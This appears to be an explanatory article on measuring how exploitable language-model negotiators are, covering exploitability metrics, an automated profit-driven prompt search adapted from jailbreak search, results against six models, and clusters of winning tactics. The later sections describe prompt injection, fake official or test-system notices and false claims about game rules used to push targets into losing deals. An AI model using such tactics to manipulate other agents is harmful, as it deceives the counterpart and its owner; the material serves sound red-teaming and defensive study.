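# Searching for exploitative strategies against language-model negotiators

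## What does it mean to exploit a negotiator, and how is it measured?

A language-model negotiator is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot, bargaining over a price or a contract for a person or a firm. Its owner gives it written instructions and a private limit, such as the highest price it may pay, and it trades messages and offers with another party until they agree or one gives up. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists several such systems already in use: Walmart runs agents from the company Pactum on small contracts with thousands of suppliers, Alibaba's Accio bargains with suppliers over prices, and a tool called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the marketplace Xianyu.

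An opposing party exploits a negotiator when, instead of bargaining in an ordinary way, it finds and profits from whatever behaviour gets the most out of that particular system. This might be an absurd opening offer, a false deadline, or a message that poses as an official notice. Human negotiators face the same risk, but a firm may run one model with one set of instructions across thousands of contracts, so a weakness in it is present in all of them.

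Researchers look for exploitative strategies with automated search, public competitions between prompt writers, simple hand-written strategies and specially trained opponents. Each method needs a way to measure how badly a negotiator did, which requires a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. The target is the negotiator under test, defined as a model together with its instructions, because the same model may accept different deals under a different prompt. The counterpart is the party that bargains against the target.

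### Dividing 100 points

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game simple enough to check by hand. Two players divide 100 points. If they reach a deal, each receives its share minus a cost of 30, and each knows only its own cost. They alternate for at most ten turns, and on each turn a player can send a free-form message, make or answer an offer, or do both. If the turns run out or either player walks away, both receive nothing.

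A party's outside option is what it gets without a deal, here 0. Negotiation handbooks call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The reservation value is the worst terms a party can accept without doing worse than its outside option, here a share of 30. Surplus is what a party gains beyond its reservation value, so a share of 50 brings a surplus of 20. The two sides' costs total 60 of the 100 points, so any deal leaves a surplus of 40 for them to share.

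| Outcome (counterpart / target) | Counterpart's surplus | Target's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 / 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 70 / 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 95 / 5 | 65 | −25 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Any split that gives the target less than 30 is a losing deal because it leaves the target worse off than refusing, and the model's owner bears the loss. Game theorists call accepting such a deal a dominated choice, since refusing is better whatever the counterpart knows or intends.

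*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get on the open market for $2 and the seller could sell there for $1. These market prices are their reservation values. Both sides gain from a trade at any price in between, and at $1.50 they split the $1 gain evenly. If the buyer talks the seller down to 80 cents, the seller loses 20 cents compared with selling on the market, even if every message in the conversation was polite and plausible.

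### The best response to a fixed target

The natural way to ask how exploitable a target is: how much could a counterpart earn against it, if the counterpart played as well as possible? The strategy that earns the most against one given opponent is the best response to that opponent. Wang and colleagues make it the goal of their search. In symbols:

$$\phi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\phi \in \Phi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, s_C(\phi, \pi) \,\right]$$

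Here π is the target, which does not change. The strategy φ is a complete plan of what the counterpart writes and offers at every point, and Φ is the set of strategies open to the counterpart. The counterpart's surplus in one episode, meaning one full negotiation, is s_C. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over chance, which matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same offer in the same words may succeed on one occasion and fail on the next.

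Suppose a target always accepts a 70/30 split in the counterpart's favor, accepts 80/20 half the time and accepts 95/5 one time in ten. For simplicity, suppose also that a refusal ends the talks and leaves each side with 30. Relative to that 30, the counterpart gains an average of 40 by offering 70/30, 25 by offering 80/20 and 6.5 by offering 95/5. Its best choice is 70/30, and the target loses nothing. If the counterpart finds a message that makes the target accept 95/5 seven times in ten, its average gain from that offer rises to 45.5. The offer becomes its best response, and the target loses an average of 17.5 per episode. Only the message has changed, so a search over numeric offers alone would miss much of what a language model can fall for.

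The answer therefore depends on what Φ contains. Wang and colleagues let the counterpart do anything the rules of the game permit, including lying about the rules and using prompt injection, which is text in a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction. The answer also depends on the target staying the same. If the owner rewrites the target's instructions, the result is a new target with its own best response.

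Researchers can't try every possible text, so they report the best strategy they found. Wang and colleagues used profit-driven search, a program that rewrites the counterpart's instructions and keeps the versions that earn the most. No strategy earns more than the true best response, so, apart from sampling noise, the result of any search is a lower bound on how exploitable the target is.

### Turning the best response into a number

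The most direct measure is the counterpart's average surplus under the best strategy found. In the 100-point game, the two surpluses in any deal add up to 40, so an average above 40 proves that the target accepted losing deals. Against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the optimised counterpart averaged 65.00 over 20 episodes, getting a 95/5 split every time.

A high figure could come from a counterpart that was strong to begin with, so Wang and colleagues also ran the same counterpart model with plain instructions and reported the gain from optimisation. Against GPT-OSS-120B the plain counterpart earned 20.5, so the gain was 44.5. Across six target models the plain counterpart earned between 20.25 and 22.00, close to an even split, and these results did not distinguish one target from another. After optimisation the range was 39.10 to 65.00. The gain is an imperfect measure because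 it shrinks if the plain counterpart already bargains hard, so two studies with different baselines can report different gains for the same target.

The shortfall below refusal matters more to the target's owner. It is how far the target's average surplus falls below 0, the surplus it could have had by refusing a deal. For GPT-OSS-120B, the shortfall was 25.

These measures can rank the same models differently. The optimised counterpart earned an average of 42.40 against Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 and 39.10 against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which makes GPT-5.2 look slightly harder to exploit. But Kimi-K2 lost 2.40 per episode, while GPT-5.2 lost 13.10. Kimi-K2's figure and its counterpart's add up to 40, as they must if every episode ended in a deal, and the average deal was about 72/28 in the counterpart's favour. For GPT-5.2 the two figures add up to only 26, probably because about 7 of the 20 episodes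 ended without a deal. In the other 13, the counterpart must then have averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20, roughly a 90/10 split. The interval that Wang and colleagues report for GPT-5.2, about 25 to 53, is as wide as such a mixture would make it. The counterpart's average would then look moderate only because it combines very unequal deals with episodes that had no deal.

A fourth figure, the losing-deal rate, is how often a negotiator accepts a deal worse than none. Liang and Xu report it for ordinary bargaining, with no optimised counterpart. They had nine models negotiate the quantity and payment in a supply contract, each against a copy of itself, under instructions to refuse any deal that lost money. The weakest tier of models accepted losing deals in 19.2% of negotiations and the middle tier in 0.6%. The flagship tier, which included GPT-5.2, accepted none, whereas GPT-5.2 made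 roughly 13 losing deals in 20 in the 100-point game. The two games differ, so the comparison is loose. But difficulty with arithmetic is a poor explanation for the losses in the 100-point game, which requires only subtracting 30, while the supply contract required the buyer to estimate its revenue under uncertain demand.

Most of the weaker models' losing deals came from arithmetic errors. Liang and Xu traced 109 of the 138 losing deals in their main experiment to buyers who agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. A losing-deal rate alone therefore mixes miscalculation with successful manipulation, and separating the two requires comparing results against an ordinary counterpart with results against an optimised one.

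Many bargaining studies report the share of the surplus that each side captured, but shares stop making sense when one side's surplus is negative. At 95/5, for example, the counterpart has captured 162% of the available 40 points. Liang and Xu therefore left losing deals out of their analysis of what drives the division of surplus. That is reasonable for their question, but losing deals matter most for measuring exploitation. Reporting surplus in points avoids this problem.

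### The worst strategy and the worst episode

The measures above are averages over many episodes with the same strategy. They are easily confused with the result of the worst single episode, the conversation where the target did the most damage to its owner's interests.

An average payoff cannot distinguish a rare disaster from a slight, steady disadvantage. Suppose a target splits evenly in 19 episodes out of 20 and accepts 95/5 in the other. Its worst episode is −25, the same as GPT-OSS-120B's worst, but it averages 17.75 and its counterpart averages 22.25. The counterpart's average is close to the 22.00 that the plain counterpart earned against GLM-4.6, one of the targets that Wang and colleagues tested. It would also be about the same if every split were 52/48.

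The worst episode in a study tends to get worse as more episodes are run. A randomised model may never make a mistake in 20 runs that it makes three times in 1,000, so worst episodes from studies of different sizes are not comparable. An average settles down as episodes accumulate. It also matches what an adversary can use, because a counterpart profits from a strategy it can repeat, while a fluke acceptance earns it 65 points only once. Which figure an owner should care about depends on the stakes. A retailer with ten thousand small supply contracts will care mostly about the average. Someone who lets a model negotiate the sale of a house has only one episode, and will want to know how often the model accepts a ruinous offer.

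### Why a zero-sum score does not carry over

The idea of exploitability comes from games such as poker, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. Its reference point is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Exploitability measures the distance from that point. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on computing equilibria, describes it as the amount players can gain by changing strategy unilaterally. For n players, each with strategy π_i and expected payoff v_i, a common form is:

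$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\pi_i'} v_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - v_i(\pi)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is what player i could gain by switching to its best response while the other players keep their strategies, π₋ᵢ. At an equilibrium, every bracketed expression is zero.

A two-player zero-sum game has a single value, the result that each player can guarantee with perfect play. A player's exploitability is the gap between that value and the player's result against the best response to their strategy. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round to paper. The value of the game is 0 and their result is −1, so the gap is 1.

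The gap can be large even when an agent's results in ordinary matches look respectable. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. The agent lost 0.72 per game against an opponent close to equilibrium. An exact best response would have won 4.78 from it, summed over the two seats, or about 2.4 per game. A best response to an agent that played at random would have won slightly less, 4.74.

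One way bargaining differs from poker is that the counterpart's gain need not equal the target's loss. Suppose one strategy gets the target to accept a 71/29 split every time, while another gets it to accept 95/5 in six episodes out of ten and reaches no deal in the rest. Relative to no deal, the counterpart gains an average of 41 per episode with the first strategy and the target loses 1. With the second, the counterpart gains 39 and the target loses 15. A profit-seeking counterpart will choose the first strategy, so a researcher who measures the target against that best response will report a loss of 1, even though a loss of 15 was possible. Such a counterpart is a fair model of most commercial opponents, but it does not necessarily find the strategy that harms the target most.

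An agent that always walks away scores 0 in every episode of the 100-point game. No strategy can earn anything from it or push it into a loss, so it gets a perfect result on both the counterpart's surplus and the shortfall below refusal. It is also useless, because it gives up 20 points whenever an even split is available. Timbers and colleagues describe the opposite problem in chess, where an excellent player with one beatable line of play and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable in the formal sense, since each loses to its best response. Quitting gets the worst possible score in chess, where it means a loss, and a perfect score in bargaining, where it is safe. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat an agent, which separates the strong chess player from the one who resigns. This would not help with the walk-away agent, which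 no amount of training can exploit. Its weakness shows up in its average result against ordinary counterparts.

The counterpart's surplus alone is a poor measure of exploitation. Suppose a target accepts any share of 31 or more and rejects anything lower. The best response is to offer exactly 31, which earns the counterpart 39 and the target 1. The counterpart earned almost the same surplus against GPT-5.2, 39.10, but GPT-5.2 lost 13 points per episode. The hypothetical target never makes a losing deal, and accepting 31 is the correct decision if the offer really is final.

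Being outbargained is different from accepting a losing deal, which is one worse than refusing. If refusing is worth 30 points, a negotiator who settles at 60/40 has gained 10. Whether they could have had more depends on the other side's limit, which they cannot see. If the counterpart would have settled for 50, they could have had 10 more points, but if it had an outside option worth 55, then 60/40 was close to the best available. A losing deal can be identified from the target's own limit alone, so an automatic check can prevent it. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit verification for weaker models. In the 100-point game, a single line of code that blocks any share under 30 would ensure that the target never does worse than refusing, though the counterpart could still take 69 or 70.

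Steady concessions count as well as losing deals. Measured against an even split, a target that settles at 60/40 every time gives up 10 points per episode. A target that splits evenly but accepts 95/5 once in 20 episodes gives up 45 points that time, an average of 2.25 per episode. Over many contracts, the first target loses far more. Wang and colleagues define an adversary by results, so hard but honest bargaining counts if it reliably leaves the target worse off. That definition makes sense for an owner adding up money. Steady concessions and rare large losses should be reported separately because they require different fixes.

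### Measuring against a computed equilibrium

Bargaining also has no single equilibrium value to serve as a zero point, as poker does. In the 100-point game, any split from 70/30 to 30/70 is a Nash equilibrium, because if both players insist on the same division, neither gains by moving. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) starts from two classic ways of narrowing this range. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two surpluses, which in a symmetrical case is the even split (20 × 20 = 400, against 30 × 10 = 300 at 60/40). In Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, delay reduces both players' payoffs, which produces a unique equilibrium where the more patient side gets more. Liang and Xu note that without a penalty for delay, theory does not determine the division.

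The 2026 workshop paper *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tests language models in games whose equilibria can be calculated exactly: auctions, markets, and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. It compares the models' results with the equilibrium prediction and tests them against rational and adversarial opponents. The models systematically departed from equilibrium. They conceded too much, gave way to strategic pressure and to anchoring, where an extreme opening figure pulls later offers towards it, and often reached results that wasted value even in simple games. The paper proposes adversarial training and self-play as remedies.

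The exact zero point is an advantage over the before-and-after comparison of Wang and colleagues, which depends on a baseline someone had to choose. However, it restricts the method to games simple enough to solve, and a departure from equilibrium does not always give the counterpart something to exploit. For example, suppose two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the equilibrium is to bid half one's value. A model that values the item at 60 but bids 50, well above the equilibrium bid of 30, overpays when it wins. Its rival gains nothing from this and wins less often. If a model can be talked into bidding 5, its rival can win the item for 6. Only the second model is exploitable in the sense of the best response. Wasted value is ambiguous in the same way, since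 a failed deal can hurt both sides.

The auction also shows that each game needs its own indicator of exploitation. A bidder who loses an auction gets 0, so manipulation rarely drives the target below its outside option, and the shortfall below refusal is almost zero. In their own auction, where both bidders valued the item at 30, Wang and colleagues instead looked for a counterpart surplus above 25, meaning the counterpart won and paid less than 5. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the counterpart's surplus averaged 29.15.

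Distance from equilibrium can leave out a lot about how models behave in ordinary bargaining. Liang and Xu computed the equilibrium for their supply contracts and found that the models drifted towards equal shares. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but buyers got 40.2%. With patience reversed, the equilibrium share was about 91%, but buyers got 70.9%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested bargaining in which only one side knew both reservation prices. Theory predicted that the informed side would capture most of the surplus, but the uninformed side did better with all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, buyers who did not know the seller's limit took 70% of the surplus, because the informed sellers conceded towards the buyers' opening offers.

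Those sellers conceded too much, which agrees with the workshop paper, but neither result shows how far a determined counterpart could have pushed. Two pairs of agents may both settle at 50/50 every time. In one pair, each agent would refuse anything under 50, so neither can gain by changing its strategy, and the pair's exploitability is 0. In the other pair, each agent would accept 31 if the other insisted. Either could therefore raise its share from 50 to 69 and its surplus from 20 to 39, so the exploitability is 19. The two pairs' transcripts may be identical until an agent insists on more, which is why the near-even splits between Wang and colleagues' plain counterparts and all six models did not reveal what the optimised counterparts would find.

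Some authors use "exploitability" for a different quantity. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, apply it to a tournament that scores negotiators by regret, which is how much less a strategy earns than the equilibrium strategy when both face opponents playing the equilibrium. That equilibrium covers only the strategies entered in the tournament, so a counterpart strategy that nobody entered has no effect on the score, however profitable it is.

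## How does an automated search find the best strategy against one model?

Wang and colleagues' profit-driven search looks for a best response by trial and error, with each round building on earlier ones. The target model stays the same throughout, because otherwise a higher score could come from a weaker target instead of a better strategy.

### The search loop

The program rewrites a prompt, the written instructions that the counterpart's model reads before a negotiation begins. The model composes its own answer to each reply, so one prompt can produce twenty different conversations.

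The plain starting prompt contains the game's public rules, the counterpart's role and private value, the format for moves, and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. It also includes a light reminder that the counterpart need not reveal private information. The target's prompt has the same structure, so the target knows its own limit and has the goal of earning as much as it can, but the prompt contains no warning about lies or fake notices.

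Each round of the search has four steps:

1. A language model writes three new versions of every prompt in the current pool. A version may change how the counterpart talks and bargains, but it must keep the required format for moves.
2. Each new version plays K episodes against the target.
3. The program averages the counterpart's surplus over those episodes.
4. The four versions with the highest averages become the pool for the next round, and the program discards everything else, including the prompts they came from.

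The score of a version c is therefore

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_C^{(k)}$$

where the last term is the counterpart's surplus in episode k. After five rounds the program returns the highest-scoring prompt in the final pool. Four prompts with three rewrites each make 12 versions per round, so a search tests at most 60. If the pool starts with a single prompt, it grows to four only after the second round, and the total is 48. Wang and colleagues do not report K or name the model that does the rewriting, so the number of negotiations behind each search is unknown.

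The rewriting step in the pseudocode takes only the parent prompt and the number of versions to write. Without the transcripts, the rewriting model has no information about why a prompt earned what it did. All the improvement therefore comes from selection. Most rewrites are useless, and the few that earn more become the starting point for the next set.

Selecting by average profit is unreliable when K is small. Suppose K is 5 and one version gets the target to accept a 70/30 split every time, earning 40. Another version offers 95/5, which the target accepts half the time, so its true average is 32.5. In five episodes, the 95/5 version has about a 19% chance of four or more acceptances, which would give it a score of 52 or 65 and rank it above the better strategy. With 12 versions competing in a round, some of the winners' scores will be partly due to luck.

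For this reason, the published results come from new episodes rather than the search scores. After each search, Wang and colleagues ran the chosen prompt and the plain starting prompt for 20 new episodes each against the same target. Luck during the search does not carry over to new episodes, so the chosen prompt's new average is an unbiased estimate of what it earns.

Discarding the parents is an odd choice. A strong prompt is lost even if all three of its rewrites are worse, so the best prompt after round five can be weaker than the best after round three. Keeping the parents would only have required some extra episodes to score them again.

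### Profit in place of a judge

Wang and colleagues adapted their loop from a search for jailbreak prompts, messages that get a chatbot to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote variants of a request while another, the judge, scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The program carried the highest-scoring variants into the next round and stopped as soon as a reply scored 10.

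A chatbot's reply is only text, so a jailbreak search needs a judge to decide whether the reply counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write that the judge is often a highly imperfect version of the criteria researchers care about. They add that changing the judge changes the measured success rate and can even change which model looks weakest.

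In a bargaining game, the rules determine the score. Players make offers in a fixed format that a program can read, and if the target accepts 95/5, the counterpart's surplus is 65 regardless of how anyone judges the conversation. Wang and colleagues replaced the judge's score with this surplus. With no top score to reach, the search uses all its rounds instead of stopping at the first success. It also doesn't need the filter for off-topic variants that the jailbreak search needed, because the program drops irrelevant messages that earn nothing, and any that earn money are strategies worth keeping.

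Because the program ranks every version by money alone, it doesn't need a list of known attacks or a way to classify messages as threats, lies or fair offers. A fixed list covers only the tactics its writers thought of, and it would have missed much here, since most of the winning messages read like hard or deceptive bargaining and few like jailbreaks. The search still depends on what the rewriting model learned from its training text about haggling and about messages that pose as instructions, because it can't select a tactic that the model never proposes.

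Replacing the judge with a computed score loses information. A rejected 95/5 offer scores 0 whether the target nearly accepted it or dismissed it at once, while a judge reading the transcript could reward the near miss. Averaging over several episodes recovers part of that information, because a prompt that works one time in ten scores 6.5 instead of 0. The outcome must also be a number that a program can compute. A contract that covers delivery dates, service quality and liability as well as price has no such number until someone acts as a judge and puts a value on each term. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to structured settings with outcomes that can be checked.

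Profit is also a useful signal because a real opponent knows its own. A buyer that values an item at $80 and pays $45 knows it gained $35, without knowing anything about the seller's costs or instructions. Because the search never uses the target's surplus or prompt, a buyer that could negotiate repeatedly with the same system, or with a copy of it, could run the same search.

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already used payoffs to guide a search, in this case by evolving a buyer's emotions. Before each message, the buyer's model received a line such as "You feel angry", and a table of probabilities determined which of seven emotions would follow which. A table's score was the buyer's savings, reduced for long negotiations and set to zero if there was no deal. In each generation, the program combined and altered the best tables and carried the very best over unchanged, so that,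 unlike in the search of Wang and colleagues, they could not be lost. Against sellers with no emotional instructions, the evolved buyers saved more than buyers with no emotions or one fixed emotion.

Long and colleagues searched a much smaller set of strategies, since 49 probabilities and a randomness setting describe almost all of a buyer's policy. Such a buyer can learn when to sound angry, but the search cannot produce a false claim about the rules of the game. Rewriting the whole prompt makes both tactics possible, but the set of strategies is then so large that 60 attempts cover almost none of it.

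### Four games and six targets

Wang and colleagues ran the search in four games. Each game lasts at most ten turns, and the players can send free-form messages as well as make moves.

In the 100-point game, which they call ultimatum bargaining, a deal leaves 40 points to share. In bilateral trade, the counterpart is a buyer and the target is a seller. The two exchange messages about a day's rental of an H100, an AI chip. The rental is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $40, so any price in between benefits both, and a deal again creates a joint surplus of 40.

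In the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own sealed bid, both bidders value the item at 30 and a coin toss decides ties. If both bid 15, each wins half the time and earns 7.5 on average. The counterpart can use the conversation before bidding to persuade the target to bid low.

In the provision-point game, two contributors fund a project that goes ahead if they commit at least 100 in total. If it goes ahead, it is worth 70 to each of them. Neither sees what the other has committed. If the total falls short, both get their money back and gain nothing. If each commits 50, each gains 20. The counterpart can gain up to 70 by persuading the target to pay nearly all of the 100, and the target loses money if it commits more than 70 and the project goes ahead.

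The six targets were GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. GPT-5.2 played the counterpart in every case, so differences between targets do not come from differences in the opponent's ability. GPT-5.2 therefore bargained against itself when it was the target. Each pair of game and target had its own search, for a total of 24 searches and at most 1,440 candidate prompts.

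### What the search gained

The table shows the counterpart's average surplus with the plain prompt and then with the optimised one. Each average comes from the 20 new episodes.

| Target | Ultimatum bargaining | First-price auction | Bilateral trade | Project funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 → 65.00 | 12.20 → 29.15 | 29.10 → 60.26 | 14.50 → 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 → 64.45 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.00 → 45.50 |
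| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 → 57.85 | 6.80 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 → 55.25 | 9.15 → 27.60 | 24.80 → 45.25 | 16.00 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.40 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.10 | 7.62 → 16.80 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.50 → 31.30 |
| Average that proves a loss for the target | above 40 | none | above 40 | above 40 |

All 24 averages rose, by as little as 6.00 against Qwen3-32B in the auction and as much as 55.50 against GPT-OSS-120B in project funding. The last row extends the test from the 100-point game to bilateral trade and project funding, because the two sides' combined gain is capped in those games too, at 40.

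In ultimatum bargaining, all six targets ended below their outside option on average. Qwen3-32B lost 24.45 per episode, almost as much as GPT-OSS-120B, while MiniMax-M2.5 lost 17.85 and GLM-4.6 lost 15.25. The loss for GPT-5.2 does not show in the table above because its failed deals lowered the counterpart's average to below 40.

The published results imply that every episode of bilateral trade ended in a deal. One episode without a deal would count as a 0 among much higher numbers and would widen the 95% interval around the average to at least 4 points on either side, but none of the published intervals for this game extends further than 3.5. The target's average is therefore exactly 40 minus the counterpart's. GPT-OSS-120B rented out the chip for an average of $19.74, less than half of its cost. Qwen3-32B lost an average of $8.75 per episode, MiniMax-M2.5 lost $8.50 and GLM-4.6 lost $5.25.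 Kimi-K2 lost an average of 50 cents, which is small enough to be chance, although the counterpart's average above 40 means that Kimi-K2 lost money on at least some deals.

GPT-5.2 sold at an average of $43.25, $3.25 above its outside option. Against the plain buyer, its average was about $62, if all of those episodes ended in a deal. The search therefore found a way to take most of GPT-5.2's profit without making it sell at a loss on average, so an owner who checked only for losing deals would have seen little wrong.

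Project funding produced the most extreme result of the study. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the optimised counterpart averaged 70.00, the most the game allows. It paid nothing in any of the 20 episodes, while the target paid at least 100 for something worth 70 to it, losing at least 30 each time. Since no strategy could have earned more in those episodes, the search found a best response here, not just a lower bound on what one could earn.

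Qwen3-32B must also have lost money on average, since the counterpart earned 45.50. MiniMax-M2.5 can have gained at most 1 point, because the counterpart's 39.00 left no more than that. The averages for GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5.2 do not show whether these models lost money, because some of their projects may have gone unfunded and the target may have committed more than it needed to. Two unfunded projects in 20 would be enough to put GLM-4.6's average below zero.

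The auction has no equivalent test, and the damage there is the profit the target could have made. Against Kimi-K2 the counterpart earned 27.35, so it paid less than 3 on average for an item worth 30 to both. Kimi-K2 could usually have won the item by bidding 4. The counterpart averaged more than 25 against GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2, the level Wang and colleagues take as a sign of exploitation. Against GPT-5.2 it averaged 16.80, more than twice what the plain counterpart earned. To earn that much, it must have paid an average of 13.20 or less when it won.

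These targets ran on minimal instructions. When Wang and colleagues added warnings drawn from the losing episodes, the targets did much better against the same counterparts. The results are also dated because of the models tested. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its own systems and find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI has used progressively stronger attackers of this kind to train each production model since GPT-5.2. The tests in *GPT-Red* use scenarios from a prompt injection competition, so later models are probably better at ignoring fake official notices, but they may be no better against a buyer who opens with a low offer and refuses to move.

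### Problems with the reported statistics

Each row of the published results gives the increase in the counterpart's surplus and a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to show how far chance could have moved the figure. The interval is centred on the surplus after the search, although Wang and colleagues label it as the interval for the increase. For GPT-5.2 in ultimatum bargaining, the increase is 18.85, but the printed interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92. Its midpoint is 39.10, the counterpart's final average.

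Moving that interval to the correct centre gives a rough range of 5 to 33 for the increase. The true range is a little wider, because the plain counterpart's average is also uncertain. The increase against GPT-5.2 is therefore real but poorly measured. The correction barely matters for most other targets in this game, since their increases are above 20 and their intervals are only a few points wide.

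Wang and colleagues also test the increase with p-values, which give the probability of an increase at least this large if the search had no effect. The largest is 0.023, for Qwen3-32B in the auction. That is modest evidence when it is one of 24 comparisons, but nearly all the others are far smaller.

Some intervals have zero width. The one for GPT-OSS-120B in ultimatum bargaining runs from 65.0 to 65.0 because all 20 episodes ended in the same split. This overstates the certainty, since a prompt that worked only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of working 20 times in a row.

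The treatment of invalid moves is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues drop an episode from the analysis if a player's output does not match any legal move, explaining that they are studying manipulation within valid play. But they also state that ultimatum bargaining automatically rejects invalid offers and logs them, so it is unclear when an invalid move led only to a rejected offer and when it removed the whole episode. The result tables do not show how many episodes were dropped.

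The number of unreadable episodes matters because a message that confuses the target can cause them. Suppose a prompt gets the target to accept 95/5 in ten episodes and to answer in gibberish in ten more. Leaving out the unreadable episodes gives the counterpart an average of 65. Counting them as failed deals, as they probably would be for a real firm, gives 32.5. If the search also ignored such episodes, it would have favoured prompts like this one over more reliable prompts that earned more overall. Leaving out unreadable episodes is unlikely to fully explain the large gains in bilateral trade and ultimatum bargaining, but the exact figures depend on it.

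### Testing many strategies without selection

A search can also aim for variety. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had a model write about 30,000 strategies for a buyer, about 12 from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects as far from bargaining as Soviet history and the mathematics of neural networks. In one strategy, the buyer's payment software supposedly cannot go above $3. They used the articles because language models asked directly for manipulative tactics came up with conventional ones. Wang and colleagues' search may have the same limit, since its rewriting model also works without outside material.

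Huang and colleagues tested the strategies on a seller of coffee beans. Each bean is worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, and the two have five turns to agree. When GPT-5 played both sides without special instructions, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price that benefited both. Against the generated strategies, GPT-5 as the seller made a losing deal in 0.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.2%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, made one in 17.1%.

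The low 0.5% rate is not comparable to the losses in the 100-point game. It is the rate for a strategy picked from the whole pool, including the thousands that do not work, while the averages of Wang and colleagues are for a single strategy that a search had picked because it worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only when the quantities behind them are comparable.

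The 0.5% could arise because every strategy succeeds about once in 200 attempts, in which case a dishonest buyer gains little from any of them. It could also arise because one strategy in 200 succeeds every time, and a buyer who found that strategy could use it in every purchase. Rerunning each successful strategy many times would show which explanation is closer to the truth. The selection step in the profit-driven search already does this, because a version must earn a high average over several episodes to be kept. A pool of 30,000 strategies would also give such a search a far more varied starting point than one plain prompt.

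## Which tactics did the automated search arrive at?

The search selects strategies by how much money they earn, which doesn't show why they work. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the optimised counterparts' messages from the transcripts into 21 clusters, each with a description and a printed example. Some clusters contain ordinary haggling, while others contain false claims about how the game works or fake official notices that order the target to accept.

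### Grouping the messages

For each game, Wang and colleagues collected the counterpart's messages and a short stretch of conversation around the decisive moment. They used TF-IDF to turn each snippet into a list of numbers, one per word, with high numbers for words that are frequent in that snippet and rare in the rest. They then used t-SNE to place the snippets on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and k-means to divide the map into clusters by assigning each snippet to the nearest of several centre points. They used a language model only to read the finished clusters and give each one a short label.

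Because the labels came last, nobody had to decide in advance which tactics to look for. But the clusters are less reliable than they look on the map. TF-IDF compares vocabulary, not meaning, so two buyers who make the same threat in different words can end up far apart. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. K-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain that many. Wang and colleagues used three for the auction and six for each of the other games, without explaining the choice. The labels also overlap, with "Authority Impersonation" occurring in five of them, across all four games.

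The appendix does not give the size of each cluster or the profit each tactic earned, and it does not match clusters to target models. The clusters are therefore evidence that the optimised counterparts used these tactics, but not that the tactics worked. Two of the clusters are harmless. In one, the counterpart proposes a 50/50 split of the 100 points and calls it fair, which earns it 20, about what the plain counterpart earned. In the other, it openly suggests that both players put 50 into the shared project. Wang and colleagues warn that some clusters are normal negotiation and that the list should not be read as a set of attacks.

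The other 19 clusters can be sorted by what is asked of the target. A message that contains both a false claim of authority and a misstatement of the rules is classified here as fake authority.

| | 100-point game | Auction | Bilateral trade | Project funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining, including bluffs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| False statements about the game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
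| Fake authority or test system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### Hard bargaining

Most of the tactics the search found appear in negotiation handbooks. In the 100-point game, the counterpart opens by asking for 76 points and offers a short menu of similar splits. The split most generous to the target leaves it with 30 points, exactly its reservation value. In bilateral trade, one buyer offers half of the seller's cost, mentions a cheaper supplier and says it must decide today. Another acts as though the deal were nearly closed and asks for one easy price. A gentler buyer opens at $50 and, when the seller asks for $60, proposes $55, so that each small step encourages another.

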